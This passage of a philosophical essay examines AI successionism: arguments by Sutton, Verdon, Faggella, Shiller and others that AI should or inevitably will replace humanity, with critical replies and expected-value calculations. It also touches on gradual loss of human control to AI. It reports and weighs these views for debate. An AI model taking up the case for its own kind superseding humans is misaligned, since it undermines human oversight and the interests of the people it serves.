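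The philosopher Allen Buchanan gives a better reason to expect equality to survive. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), he treats being a person as a threshold, which anyone meets who can reason about what to do and answer to others for it. Reasoning better does not give anyone extra rights, so a brilliant judge has no stronger right to life than a foolish one. Enhanced people would therefore still be persons, with no higher moral status than anyone else.

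The philosopher Nicholas Agar disagrees. His book *Humanity's End* (2010) opposed radical enhancement mainly because it would cost the enhanced much of what they value as humans. Agar's *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (2012) considers what it would cost everyone else:

1. There can be more than one threshold. A language school may have beginner, intermediate and advanced classes, and small differences within a class don't matter, but large ones do.
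2. People already recognise three levels of moral status, those of rocks, animals that can feel, and persons. Reasoning can improve without limit, so there is probably a fourth level above ours.
3. We can't describe this level, but that proves little. If its members are set apart by a kind of reasoning, anyone who fully understood that reasoning would already be one of them.
4. People think it acceptable to perform painful and lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. "Post-persons" might be equally entitled to experiment on us, and as our descendants they would find us especially useful.
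5. Nobody has a duty to create post-persons, so people should not risk doing so.

Agar assumes that post-persons would behave morally and treat us exactly as we deserve. He also expects us to share little in the benefits, just as doctors would offer a new treatment for Parkinson's disease to a monkey only after treating every human patient.

The second step is the weakest. Rocks have no moral status because nothing can go well or badly for them, not because they are poor at reasoning. Rocks, animals and persons are therefore not three points on a single scale that we can extend upwards. The fourth step also won't persuade anyone who thinks the experiments on monkeys are wrong. A person can understand that someone plans to sacrifice them, object, and demand a justification, which a monkey can't do. People would still have that ability if cleverer beings arrived. Buchanan seems to have the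 better argument.

However, enhanced people could act on a belief in their higher status even if it were wrong. Aristocrats ruled for centuries without proving their superiority. Gray's *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (2020) describes less violent dangers that follow from Agar's view. The enhanced might exclude other people from civil society, or overrule them for their own good. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (2015) explains how they might justify this. Adults run political systems that are too complicated for children, and the enhanced might claim the same right to run systems too complicated for us. But most children eventually get the vote, while unenhanced adults would be shut out for life.

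Catholic teaching avoids the problem of thresholds by holding that human dignity comes from God, who created people in his image. If so, no enhancement could raise one person's worth above another's, and nobody could lose theirs by falling behind. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about protecting the human person in "the time of artificial intelligence". The pope signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on workers' rights during industrialisation. The date links AI to an older question about what the powerful owe to people whose labour they can replace. A religious basis for dignity will not convince everyone, but it has the advantage that it does not depend on whether people are useful.

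### Would posthumans keep people they did not need?

The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of transhumanism, separates the "coexistence view", that posthumans and humans could live side by side, from the "replacement view", that posthumans should take our place (*“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, 2026). Torres considers coexistence "totally implausible" because posthumans would run science, politics and the economy, and so would have no use for us. Torres adds that we would keep consuming finite resources that posthumans could put to what they saw as better purposes.

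Some people promoting transhumanism sound ambivalent about the rest of us. Torres's *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025) recounts an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel was asked if the human race should survive and hesitated for a long time before saying yes. His hesitation is a reason to worry about his priorities, but it isn't evidence that posthumans would get rid of anyone.

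Powerful societies sometimes protect people they don't need. India gains almost nothing from the small population of North Sentinel Island, which rejects contact with outsiders, yet it forbids anyone to land there. The Amish, who avoid much modern technology, have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to roughly 400,000 while living in the world's richest economy. They own their farms and have the same legal protection as their neighbours.

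The Cherokee were less fortunate. After prospectors found gold in Georgia, the state tried to take over Cherokee land. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there. The army expelled the Cherokee in 1838 anyway, and thousands of them died. The Cherokee had treaties and a court judgment on their side, but the people who wanted their land had more power, and the government sided with those people.

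North Sentinel is safe partly because hardly anyone wants it. Torres's argument is therefore strongest if posthumans share a crowded planet with us, and weaker if they spread into space, as Torres says many transhumanists hope. Those transhumanists imagine posthumans living in computer simulations powered by Dyson swarms, which are many solar collectors around a star. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so the owners of a swarm could leave us all of it and lose almost no energy.

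Even if posthumans could spare us with little sacrifice, they would still have to be willing to do so. Hunters wiped out Steller's sea cow within three decades of its scientific discovery, though they would have lost very little by sparing a few hundred. Posthumans might not spare us either if they wanted all the available energy or the material the Earth is made of.

Unlike sea-cow hunters, enhanced people would at least begin with a reason to care about those they might displace. The first of them would have unenhanced parents, and many would have unenhanced siblings and friends. If a tenth of the GenRich married Naturals in every generation, many GenRich families would still have Natural relatives centuries later. If the classes stopped marrying each other, those ties would disappear, and the gap in ability would grow fastest. Unenhanced people would then have to rely on whatever votes,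 property and legal rights they had kept.

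## Who wants AI to succeed humanity, and is succession inevitable?

AI successionists would give humanity's place to machines rather than to posthumans, who would at least descend from people. Some successionists would accept human extinction as part of the change, while others expect people to merge with the machines or live on under their protection. They also disagree about whether succession is a goal to work for or just something that will happen.

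### From Moravec to Faggella

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would work for us for a while and then seek their own fortunes while "we, their aged parents, silently fade away". He thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us. He also described a way for people to join the machines, in which a robot surgeon copies a conscious patient's brain into a computer, layer by layer.

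The comparison with parents makes humanity's end sound gentler than it is. Parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, but humanity has no comparable natural lifespan. If it faded away after building machines, the machines would probably be part of the cause.

Google's co-founder Larry Page is the most powerful person linked to successionism, but his views are known mainly from other people's accounts of his arguments with Elon Musk. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* cites Max Tegmark's recollection that at Musk's birthday party in 2015, Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Musk gave his own version in a December 2026 podcast interview, which Huxiu published in Chinese. He remembers telling Page that the future must include humans, not only machine consciousness. He says Page then called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly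 favours his own species, and he asked which team Page was on. Musk says this was the last straw that led him to start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Neither account shows that Page wanted people to die out, and he may have thought that free digital minds would treat us well.

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Patel asked him about succession in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025. Sutton said we can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. He thinks humanity's record is poor enough that we should be open to change, and he warned against feeling entitled to a good position because "we are here first". But he wants any change to be voluntary. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's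 *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued in an earlier talk that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical.

The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022 under the pseudonym Based Beff Jezos. Its followers want to develop AI as fast as possible. Verdon calls it a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, and has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it doesn't matter whether minds are biological or artificial. This view is compatible with human survival but doesn't require it.

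Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, sets a higher standard. He thinks the aim should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that people would "gladly prefer" to let it decide the future of life in their place (quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society). His two main criteria are consciousness and what he calls "autopoiesis". He requires consciousness because he thinks an unconscious machine would have no experiences of its own to value. Autopoiesis is a term from biology for a living thing's ability to keep producing itself, which Faggella uses for the ability to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. Kindness to humans is not one of the two criteria, so a conscious AI that wiped us out might still meet them.

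The blogger Scott Alexander is more hesitant. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, on Astral Codex Ten, he says he would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were conscious and clearly separate individuals. He also asks whether they would care about things like art and philosophy.

### The New York symposium

Sigal Samuel attended one of Faggella's gatherings, at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The organisers invited her on condition that she named only the keynote speakers she quoted. Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to a flame. He said humanity carries the flame for now, but asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry it if AI could take it much further. The audience applauded loudly.

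Over drinks afterwards, Samuel found that the guests disagreed about what should happen to people. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, though he expected only a select group of people to survive. A researcher from a major AI company didn't think anyone needed to survive. He said the human spirit would live on in AI because it had learned from human writing, and "on the cosmic level, I'm okay with it". Some of the others were transhumanists, who hope that some version of humanity continues.

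Samuel writes that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, along with staff from think tanks that help shape US policy on AI. But attending does not mean agreeing, and one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with him, which suggests that successionism is rare elsewhere.

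Samuel also mentions prominent people who have been friendly to e/acc. The investor Marc Andreessen named some of its thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile. Sam Altman once joked to Verdon that "you cannot outaccelerate me". This is good evidence that they like fast technological progress, but almost no evidence about whether they would accept human extinction.

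Nobody seems to have properly surveyed AI developers about their views on succession. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten estimated that 5 to 10 per cent would find it acceptable for AI to supplant humanity. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that few people hold the belief, but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". That is one well-connected person's impression, though it fits what Samuel saw. Even if only one developer in twenty were a successionist, the effect would depend heavily on how much influence that developer had.

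### Musk's "biological bootloader"

In August 2014, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts, Musk wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that runs when someone switches on a computer, loads the main software and hands over control. On 5 October 2026, Musk sounded much happier about the idea, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

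*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collected some of the reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and wrote that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI also took Musk to mean that we are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presented the post more mildly, as a new version of an old warning from someone still worried about AI safety.

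The post fits either reading because it does not describe what happens to people after the launch. The metaphor is not reassuring, since a bootloader has nothing left to do once the main program is running.

Musk's interviews that autumn make the milder reading more likely. In an October conversation with the biographer Walter Isaacson, translated by Huxiu, he said that people could not realistically keep final control over machines vastly more intelligent than themselves, and that no individual could stop the race to build them. In the December interview he said that digital intelligence might be millions of times greater than biological intelligence, but that humans should not step aside. He wants people to remain as a safety backstop because nobody knows how robust digital minds are. His favourite future is that of Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, where superintelligent AIs look after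 people and help them flourish.

By then Musk had faced two months of criticism and had a reason to sound friendlier to humanity. But he had also taken humanity's side against Page years earlier. He seems to expect AI to disempower people and to hope that they survive it comfortably, which is a milder position than the one Marcus accused him of holding.

### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

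Sutton gave Patel a short argument:

1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people do not agree about how it should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.
5. So succession to AI, or to people augmented with AI, is inevitable.

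Sutton is right that nobody runs the world, but countries have restrained technologies without a world government. They only had to agree about the technology in question. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which has ended nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but no case of a cloned child has been confirmed, even though talks on a binding treaty failed.

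Countries have broken other agreements. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. The successful agreements also had advantages that an AI treaty might lack. Companies could switch to other chemicals, uranium enrichment plants are hard to hide, and a cloned child would bring no country wealth or military power, whereas advanced AI could bring both. Inspectors could find the huge data centres full of specialised chips needed to train the most capable models, but this will help less if better methods let people train dangerous systems on smaller computers.

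A treaty would also have to last. If a worldwide ban on superintelligence had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a century and almost no chance of surviving for a thousand years. This is probably the strongest argument for calling succession "inevitable", as Sutton does, because people would have to keep refusing indefinitely and a single failure could undo the ban. But if the annual risk halved every decade as inspections improved and people got used to the ban, the chance of it lasting forever would be about 82 per cent. So the lack of a world government does not make succession inevitable unless the risk of failure stays high enough for long enough. Even a ban that failed after 50 years would give people that time to prepare.

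Sutton also campaigns for the situation he describes. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he urged people to "resist the calls for centralised control" of AI, because central authorities might abuse their power and become authoritarian. This is a serious worry about any body that could enforce a worldwide ban. But if people have to resist central control to prevent it, the lack of such control is partly a choice, and so are its consequences.

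Sutton's conclusion doesn't depend on his prediction that researchers will work out how intelligence works. Companies have built very capable AI by training it, without understanding in detail how it produces its answers, so superintelligence might arrive before anyone understands it. His conclusion would still hold, but his reasons for welcoming it would be weaker. Sutton told Patel that the universe is moving from replication to design. Parents can make intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works, he said, whereas we will understand the minds we design and be able to change them. By that standard, today's AI models are closer to children than to designed machines. Sutton thinks large language models are a dead end, so he may expect better-understood systems to replace them, but there is no guarantee that those systems will reach superintelligence first.

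There is no obvious reason for machine intelligence to stop at the human level, but whether researchers stop there depends on what laws and treaties allow.

The claim that the most intelligent beings gain power is less secure. It is roughly true between species, since humans have far more power than chimpanzees, but it often fails within our own. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb did not get to decide how to use it, and Sutton himself remarked that most of humanity has no say over who controls such weapons. Armies, laws and property can keep very intelligent people in subordinate jobs for life.

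But those physicists were a small group surrounded by soldiers who did not take orders from them. AI systems may end up running the armies and the companies too. If so, their intelligence would give them power mainly because people had put them in charge of everything else. Kulveit and his colleagues describe this gradual loss of control. Until then, most of the power that AI creates would probably go to the people who own it.

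Even if every premise were true, the conclusion covers very different futures. "AI-enabled, augmented humans" could be our grandchildren with brain implants, and Sutton does not say that anyone has to die. Patel accepted all four premises but still wanted to influence the result. He said that a Russian who wanted change in the 1900s should have asked what kind before supporting a revolution. He also argued that calling AIs our descendants tells us little about whether they would be good, because the Nazis were humans too. He suggested giving AI good values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on, then suggested that change should be voluntary.

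That is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. People accept something voluntarily only if they could refuse it, and if enough of them could refuse succession, it would not be inevitable.

### Does the universe want a successor?

Sutton asked Patel to set aside the human point of view and "take the point of view of the universe". He sees four great stages, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. In *The future of AI*, the summary of another talk, he calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says we should embrace it with courage and pride. Verdon bases a similar view on physics. He thinks matter tends to organise itself into systems that are better at capturing and using energy, and that intelligent civilisations do this best.

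Sutton's four stages are a very selective history of the universe. Most ordinary matter is thin gas that never became part of a star, and as far as anyone knows most planets are lifeless. Life on Earth consisted only of microbes for most of its history, and microbes still thrive. One could pick out a line of events that leads to beetles just as easily as one that leads to computers.

Verdon's argument from physics has a similar problem. The second law of thermodynamics, which Hawking used in defining life, gives the universe a direction towards disorder. Living things, computers and forest fires all speed this up slightly. If we had a duty to help the universe in the direction it is already going, we should want everything to run down as soon as possible, which Verdon presumably does not intend.

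Even if the universe did tend towards greater intelligence, it wouldn't follow that we should help. The Scottish philosopher David Hume pointed out in 1740 that writers on morality often move from what "is" the case to what "ought" to be without explaining the step. Everyone dies eventually, but doctors are not wrong to treat their patients. To complete the argument, Sutton or Verdon would have to add that whatever the universe tends towards is good, which is what a critic would dispute.

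Samuel objects to the idea of a cosmic point of view. Value is always value *to* someone, she writes, and "we're valuable to us". Neither humans nor a superintelligence matter to a galaxy. Her reply works well against appeals to the universe but less well against Faggella. If the successor he envisions had experiences, things could be valuable to it too, and he could argue that its interests outweigh ours without mentioning cosmic evolution.

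The philosopher Shannon Vallor rejects a different assumption, that humans and machines can be ranked on one scale of intelligence and that the higher-ranked is the better kind of being. In a 2024 essay for the magazine *Noema*, she argued that people can call AI "superhuman" only by reducing the idea of a human to something that completes tasks efficiently. A nurse who sits with a frightened patient, for example, is not computing an answer. In Vallor's view, outperforming us at every measurable task would not make a machine a greater version of what we are, so it would not entitle the machine to replace us.

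In Samuel's article, Vallor calls locating human value in a fixed set of traits "the naive version of humanism", and she does not conclude that people must stay as they are. Her argument also does not count against Sutton's prediction, because machines could end up with most of the power without being a better kind of being.

### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, offers an explanation for AI successionism in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). Memetics studies how ideas spread from mind to mind and compete for attention. Kulveit thinks an idea can spread partly because it relieves the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

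Someone who works at an AI company may think of themselves as a good person and believe that AI could destroy or sideline humanity, yet still help build it. They could resolve this conflict by resigning or by deciding that the danger is exaggerated. Successionism offers a third way out by treating AI as our child and its triumph as the next stage of evolution. On this view, the people who build it are heroes. If they also believe succession is inevitable, they needn't feel guilty about their part in it. Kulveit adds that chatbots may help spread milder versions of successionism, since people pay more attention to chatbots that claim to be conscious or speak of a partnership between humans and AI, and keep using them.

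This would explain why people so often make these arguments together even though the arguments do not support one another. Someone who was sure that succession was inevitable would have little need to prove that it was also good. Kulveit's explanation is plausible, but it is not based on measurement, and it is easy to tell similar stories about his own side. For example, people who warn of catastrophe may enjoy feeling that they alone have seen the danger. He replies that successionism is a special case because it does not help anyone predict or build anything and hardly any philosophers endorse it, so its popularity needs some other explanation.

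That reply is reasonable, although many true moral beliefs don't help anyone predict things either. The belief that a better successor would justify replacing us might comfort an engineer with a guilty conscience and still be true.

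## Would it be bad if humans were replaced by something better?

The philosopher Derek Shiller thinks it could be good. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), he argues that once we can build artificial beings with much better lives than ours, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and give them the Earth's resources. He rules out force and suicide. People would have fewer and fewer human children, and the last humans would live out comfortable lives in the company of their artificial successors. His reasoning is roughly this:

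1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally. They could be conscious, fall in love and write novels.
2. We could leave out many human flaws, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. We should make the lives of future generations much better whenever this would cost us comparatively little, even if different beings would then come to exist.
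4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial beings could use them to live better lives than humans would.
5. So the "good and decent thing" is to replace ourselves.

Shiller supports the principle about future generations with the example of climate change. Suppose a government burns all its coal to get rich. Under a cleaner policy, different couples would have met, so the people who suffer from the heat in 2200 would never have been born. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has not made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most people still think the policy is wrong, and Shiller concludes that we should care how well off future people are, regardless of who they are. He argues that if it is wrong to choose a worse future for a small gain, we should also choose a better one at a small sacrifice.

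Shiller considers three defences of humanity. The first is that imperfection makes life richer, to which he replies that we could design successors with the most rewarding imperfections. The second is that medicine could perfect humans, but he argues that they would still need farmland and living space. The third is that diversity is valuable. He answers that artificial beings could vary more than people do, though he would accept keeping "a token number of human beings".

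These replies work well against anyone who values humans only for some quality that a machine could also have. Shiller says his argument makes it about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life for the same purpose, which many people will find hard to accept. He acknowledges that readers may take his paper as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

### A one-in-a-thousand chance

Shiller assumes that the successors would be conscious. Someone who doubts this could still reach his conclusion by calculating expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

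Count the human future as worth 1. Suppose the successors' future is worth N if they are conscious and nothing if they are not, and let p be the probability that they are conscious. The expected value of replacement is then:

p × N + (1 − p) × 0 = pN

Suppose there is a probability p that the machines could feel, and that they would have N times the value of humanity if they could and no value if they couldn't. Replacing humanity then has the higher expected value whenever pN is greater than 1. If N is 1,000, a probability just above 0.1 per cent is enough, so by this reasoning even someone who was 99.8 per cent sure that the machines would feel nothing would have to favour replacement.

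The calculation assumes that value adds up across beings, so enough slightly pleasant lives can outweigh a smaller number of wonderful ones. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) gives an AI version of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. It compares a world of a billion people living deeply fulfilled lives with a world of 100 trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. If each human life is worth 100 and each AI life 0.01, the AI world is worth ten times as much.

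Shiller wants better lives, not just more of them, and his principle does not depend on adding them up. But he must assume that people are replaceable, meaning that nothing important is lost if equally happy or happier beings take their place.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the successors would suffer. If q is the probability that they would be as miserable as happy successors would be happy, the expected value of replacement falls to (p − q)N. With N at 1,000, p must exceed q by more than a tenth of a percentage point for replacement to be better, and nobody has evidence precise enough to show that it does.

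Another problem is that N can be as large as anyone likes. If someone claimed that a new kind of crystal felt a billion times as much joy as humanity, then by this calculation we would have to replace ourselves with crystals unless we were almost certain that the claim was false. This is a good reason to distrust the calculation when p is tiny, but a much weaker one if p is 30 per cent.

### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

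In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society of specialised modules in which science and the economy flourish but nobody is conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. If the successors had no experiences, nothing could go well or badly for them. Many people who welcome successors would agree that consciousness matters. According to The Atlantic's *The People Cheering for Humanity’s End*, transhumanists believe that a universe without minds to experience it would be meaningless, but they don't think those minds have to be human.

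Research has not settled whether AI is conscious. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed indicators of consciousness drawn from scientific theories. One was a "global workspace", which makes information available to many parts of a system at once. They concluded that no AI system then was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that was. Their method assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which some philosophers and neuroscientists deny.

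Later experiments have looked for signs of an inner life in AI models. In 2025 the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey planted concepts in the internal activity of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Hendrycks cites a 2026 study by Ren and colleagues in which AIs distinguished states that were better for them from worse ones and chose accordingly. These are signs of self-monitoring and of something that works like preference, but neither has to involve feeling, just as a chess program can tell better positions from worse ones without feeling anything.

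In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that we can judge sentience only by behaviour, because we can't observe even another person's experiences. If artificial beings behaved as though they were sentient, he argues, we should treat them as we treat our own children. But we have other evidence about children, who have brains like ours and the same ancestry. A language model learned to talk about feelings from text by people who had them, so it might talk this way whether or not it felt anything. For now, any figure for p is mostly a guess, and Shiller himself calls it "a very reasonable stance" that we may never know whether we have created artificial minds.

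### Loyalty to humanity

People might be entitled to take humanity's side even if the successors were certain to be conscious and happier than us. The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended this view in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death.

Williams imagined that benevolent aliens arrive who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They would painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our culture, because they have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble. In a harsher version, they conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Someone who relied only on impartial principles might have to agree with them. Williams thought the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

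Williams thought there is no cosmic point of view from which anything matters, so humans can only be important to someone, and they are important to us. If people are trapped in a burning building, we try to rescue them because they are human, without first asking how intelligent they are. Critics call this preference "speciesism" and compare it to racism. Williams replied that racists who have to justify themselves usually make false claims about other people's abilities, whereas "it's a human being" works as a reason without any such claim.

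In *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), Grau defends Williams against two critics. The philosopher Peter Singer answered Williams's question with "I'm on the side that does what is right", and compared loyalty to the species with tribal instinct. Julian Savulescu argued that we would hardly care if we discovered that half of all people were made of silicon, and that species membership therefore can't be what matters.

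Grau replies that our everyday idea of humanity is not genetic, and that we would keep treating our silicon neighbours as human. This is a good answer to Savulescu, but it weakens the case against artificial successors. If silicon people who live among us can be human in the sense that matters, then perhaps AIs that grew up in our families and shared our jokes could be too. In that case, loyalty would be a reason to oppose replacement by strangers, but not every replacement by machines.

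Loyalty also has limits. It may justify defending your country, but not letting a much larger neighbouring population die of thirst to keep your lawns green. Williams shows that people can prefer a human future without being confused or bigoted, but not that this preference outweighs any possible gain. Grau does not try to decide how much weight it should have.

Scott Alexander reaches a similar position in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He is uneasy about AI successors replacing humans even if they meet his conditions, such as being conscious. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take over the solar system, and feels that people should fight the aliens however cultured they are. The example is persuasive mainly because the aliens are killers, so it applies less to Shiller's proposal, in which nobody dies early.

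### What would the last humans live for?

Shiller's principle applies only if replacement requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) gives a reason to think the sacrifice could be great. By "afterlife" he means the lives of other people after our own deaths.

He asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He thinks many of their projects would seem pointless. A cancer researcher might give up, because a cure may be decades away and would help people only briefly. Writers would lose their future readers, and people who keep up a religious or national tradition would know it was about to end.

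Some of this distress would be about loved ones dying young. To remove that factor, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile but nobody dies early. He finds it plausible that people would still sink into apathy and despair, and that even food, music and sex might lose some of their appeal. By contrast, we already know that everyone now alive will die, and no government treats this as an emergency. Scheffler concludes that in some respects the existence of future people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival.

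Scheffler's claim is conjecture about how people would feel, based partly on a novel. In his commentary on the lectures, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt replied that people would still have a reason to pursue pleasure and anything else they value for its own sake. Mark Johnston, reviewing Scheffler's book in Boston Review, objected that life would become a Ponzi scheme, with each generation relying on the next to give its life meaning. Humanity will end someday, so that result is uncomfortable, but it does not show that Scheffler is wrong about how people would react.

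Danaher thinks artificial offspring could solve the problem. The people in Scheffler's infertile world despair even though the missing generations need not be their own descendants, so Danaher argues that a genetic connection does not matter. Artificial beings with values and interests similar to ours could carry on our projects, and might do so more reliably because they would be less vulnerable to disease.

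How much this would help depends on the project. A mathematician could be delighted to leave an unfinished proof to machines. A cancer researcher could still help the last human patients, but nobody would need the cure after that. A Welsh-language poet would need successors who wanted to read Welsh poetry, and designers who cared only about well-being might see no reason to create them. Scheffler's argument is therefore strongest against successors who would not care about what we leave behind.

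### Who would be worse off?

Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. On this "person-affecting" view, successors who never exist miss nothing, so their possible happiness, however great, gives us no reason to create them. A violent takeover would still be terrible, because it would kill billions of people.

The same view gives little reason to object to a gentle end for humanity. If people stopped having children, the grandchildren who were never born would not miss anything either. Only people already alive would lose anything, such as those whose projects no longer had a point. The view also implies that the government that burned all its coal harmed nobody living in 2200. Shiller says that denying we owe much to future generations is "an extreme view that has found few adherents".

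On a milder version, misery counts against creating someone but happiness does not count in favour, so the successors' own welfare could only be a reason against creating them. Shiller objects that almost any major policy does some harm in the far future, so a principle that counted only harms would forbid nearly everything. His objection is sound, but someone could count benefits to people who will exist anyway and still deny that we have a duty to create happy machines.

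Consent is a more practical obstacle. Shiller does not want to impose replacement on anyone and does not argue for stopping people from having children. If 99 per cent of people chose to have no human children, the remaining 1 per cent would still number about 80 million, roughly the population of Germany, and their descendants could carry on indefinitely. Replacement would therefore require almost everyone to agree, generation after generation. If people were free to refuse, humans and artificial beings would probably end up living side by side.

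### Making room for both

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether the future has to belong entirely to either humans or AIs. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), he argues that the human values worth protecting include tolerance and respect for other people's boundaries, so we can care about what happens to human values and still make room for minds that do not share them.

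Successors that could leave the Earth would lose very little by letting us keep it, since almost all of the Sun's light misses it. Someone who cared only about total value might still want them to take over the Earth, if they could use its sunlight better than we do. But that would increase the total by less than one part in two billion, so even a slight concern for loyalty or consent would be enough reason to let us keep it.

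In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks tries to show that replacement would be a mistake even by a calculation that counts everyone's well-being. He proposes that a community should judge a possible future by this sum over all the beings in it:

S = Σ c × w

Here w is a being's well-being and c is its connectedness, the share of the community's "pattern" that it carries. The pattern includes shared memories, relationships, laws and values. Beings that carry the same piece of the pattern divide that piece's share among them, so a trillion identical strangers have no more connectedness in total than one stranger would have if nobody else carried those pieces.

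Suppose people have a well-being of 100 and carry the whole pattern, and that AIs could carry only the most generic fifth of it. If 100 trillion AIs arrived, they would take almost all the credit for that fifth because there would be so many of them. The sum for each future would be:

| Future | S |
|---|---|
| People only | 100 |
| People and AIs with a well-being of 1 | 80.2 |
| People and AIs with a well-being of 1,000 | 280 |
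| Only AIs with a well-being of 1,000 | 200 |

The second row shows Hendrycks's answer to the Repugnant Conclusion. Vast numbers of barely happy AIs make the result worse, because they take credit away from people who are better off. But Shiller's successors would be happier than us, and the last row shows that replacement can score twice as high as the present. In this example, replacement scores higher than a world of people alone once the AIs are more than five times as well off as people.

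Hendrycks's claim that his formula "prevents replacement" is therefore too strong. His proof covers only newcomers who are worse off than the people already there. The formula does give some protection against AIs that carry very little of the pattern. If they carried only a thousandth of it, they would have to be more than a thousand times as well off as people for the formula to favor replacing people. In the example, it also ranks keeping people and adding happy AIs above replacing people with happy AIs.

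A less attractive consequence of the formula is that it gives less weight to anyone who shares little of a community's history, which could include human refugees as well as machines.

### The value of waiting

Paul Christiano's *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018) distinguishes whether an AI deserves moral concern from whether it would be a good successor, two questions that are easy to confuse. Dogs deserve moral concern, for example, but we wouldn't want them to run the world. Christiano thought some AIs with goals of their own might be good successors, and that it was worth working out which ones.

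He still thought we should strongly prefer to build aligned AI. With its help, people could study the question for as long as they needed and hand over the future later if they decided to. If they handed it over first and then discovered a mistake, they might have no way to take it back.

In the earlier example, suppose N is 1,000, there is a 1 per cent chance that the successors would be conscious, and waiting would reveal whether they would be. Replacing humanity now has an expected value of 10. If people wait and go ahead only if the answer is yes, they have a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 and a 99 per cent chance of keeping the human future, which is worth 1, for a total expected value of 10.99. Waiting is therefore better unless it adds more than a 9 per cent risk of losing both futures, for example in a nuclear war. The delay itself would lose almost nothing, since a century is only one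 ten-millionth of the time the successors' civilisation would last if it survived for a billion years.

The case for waiting looks weaker if people are already fairly confident that the successors would be conscious. If the chance of consciousness is 50 per cent, and suffering is again left out, waiting is worth an added risk of only about 0.1 per cent, because replacing humans now already has a high expected value. Including suffering strengthens the case for waiting. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the successors would be happy, a 10 per cent chance that they would be equally miserable, and a 40 per cent chance that they would feel nothing. The expected value is 400 for replacement now and 500.5 for waiting, so it would be worth accepting a risk of up to 20 per cent to find out first.

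These figures assume that research can eventually tell us whether a machine is happy, miserable or not conscious, and that people would still be able to act on the answer. If people had gradually lost control to AI by then, they might learn that their successors felt nothing but be unable to stop them.

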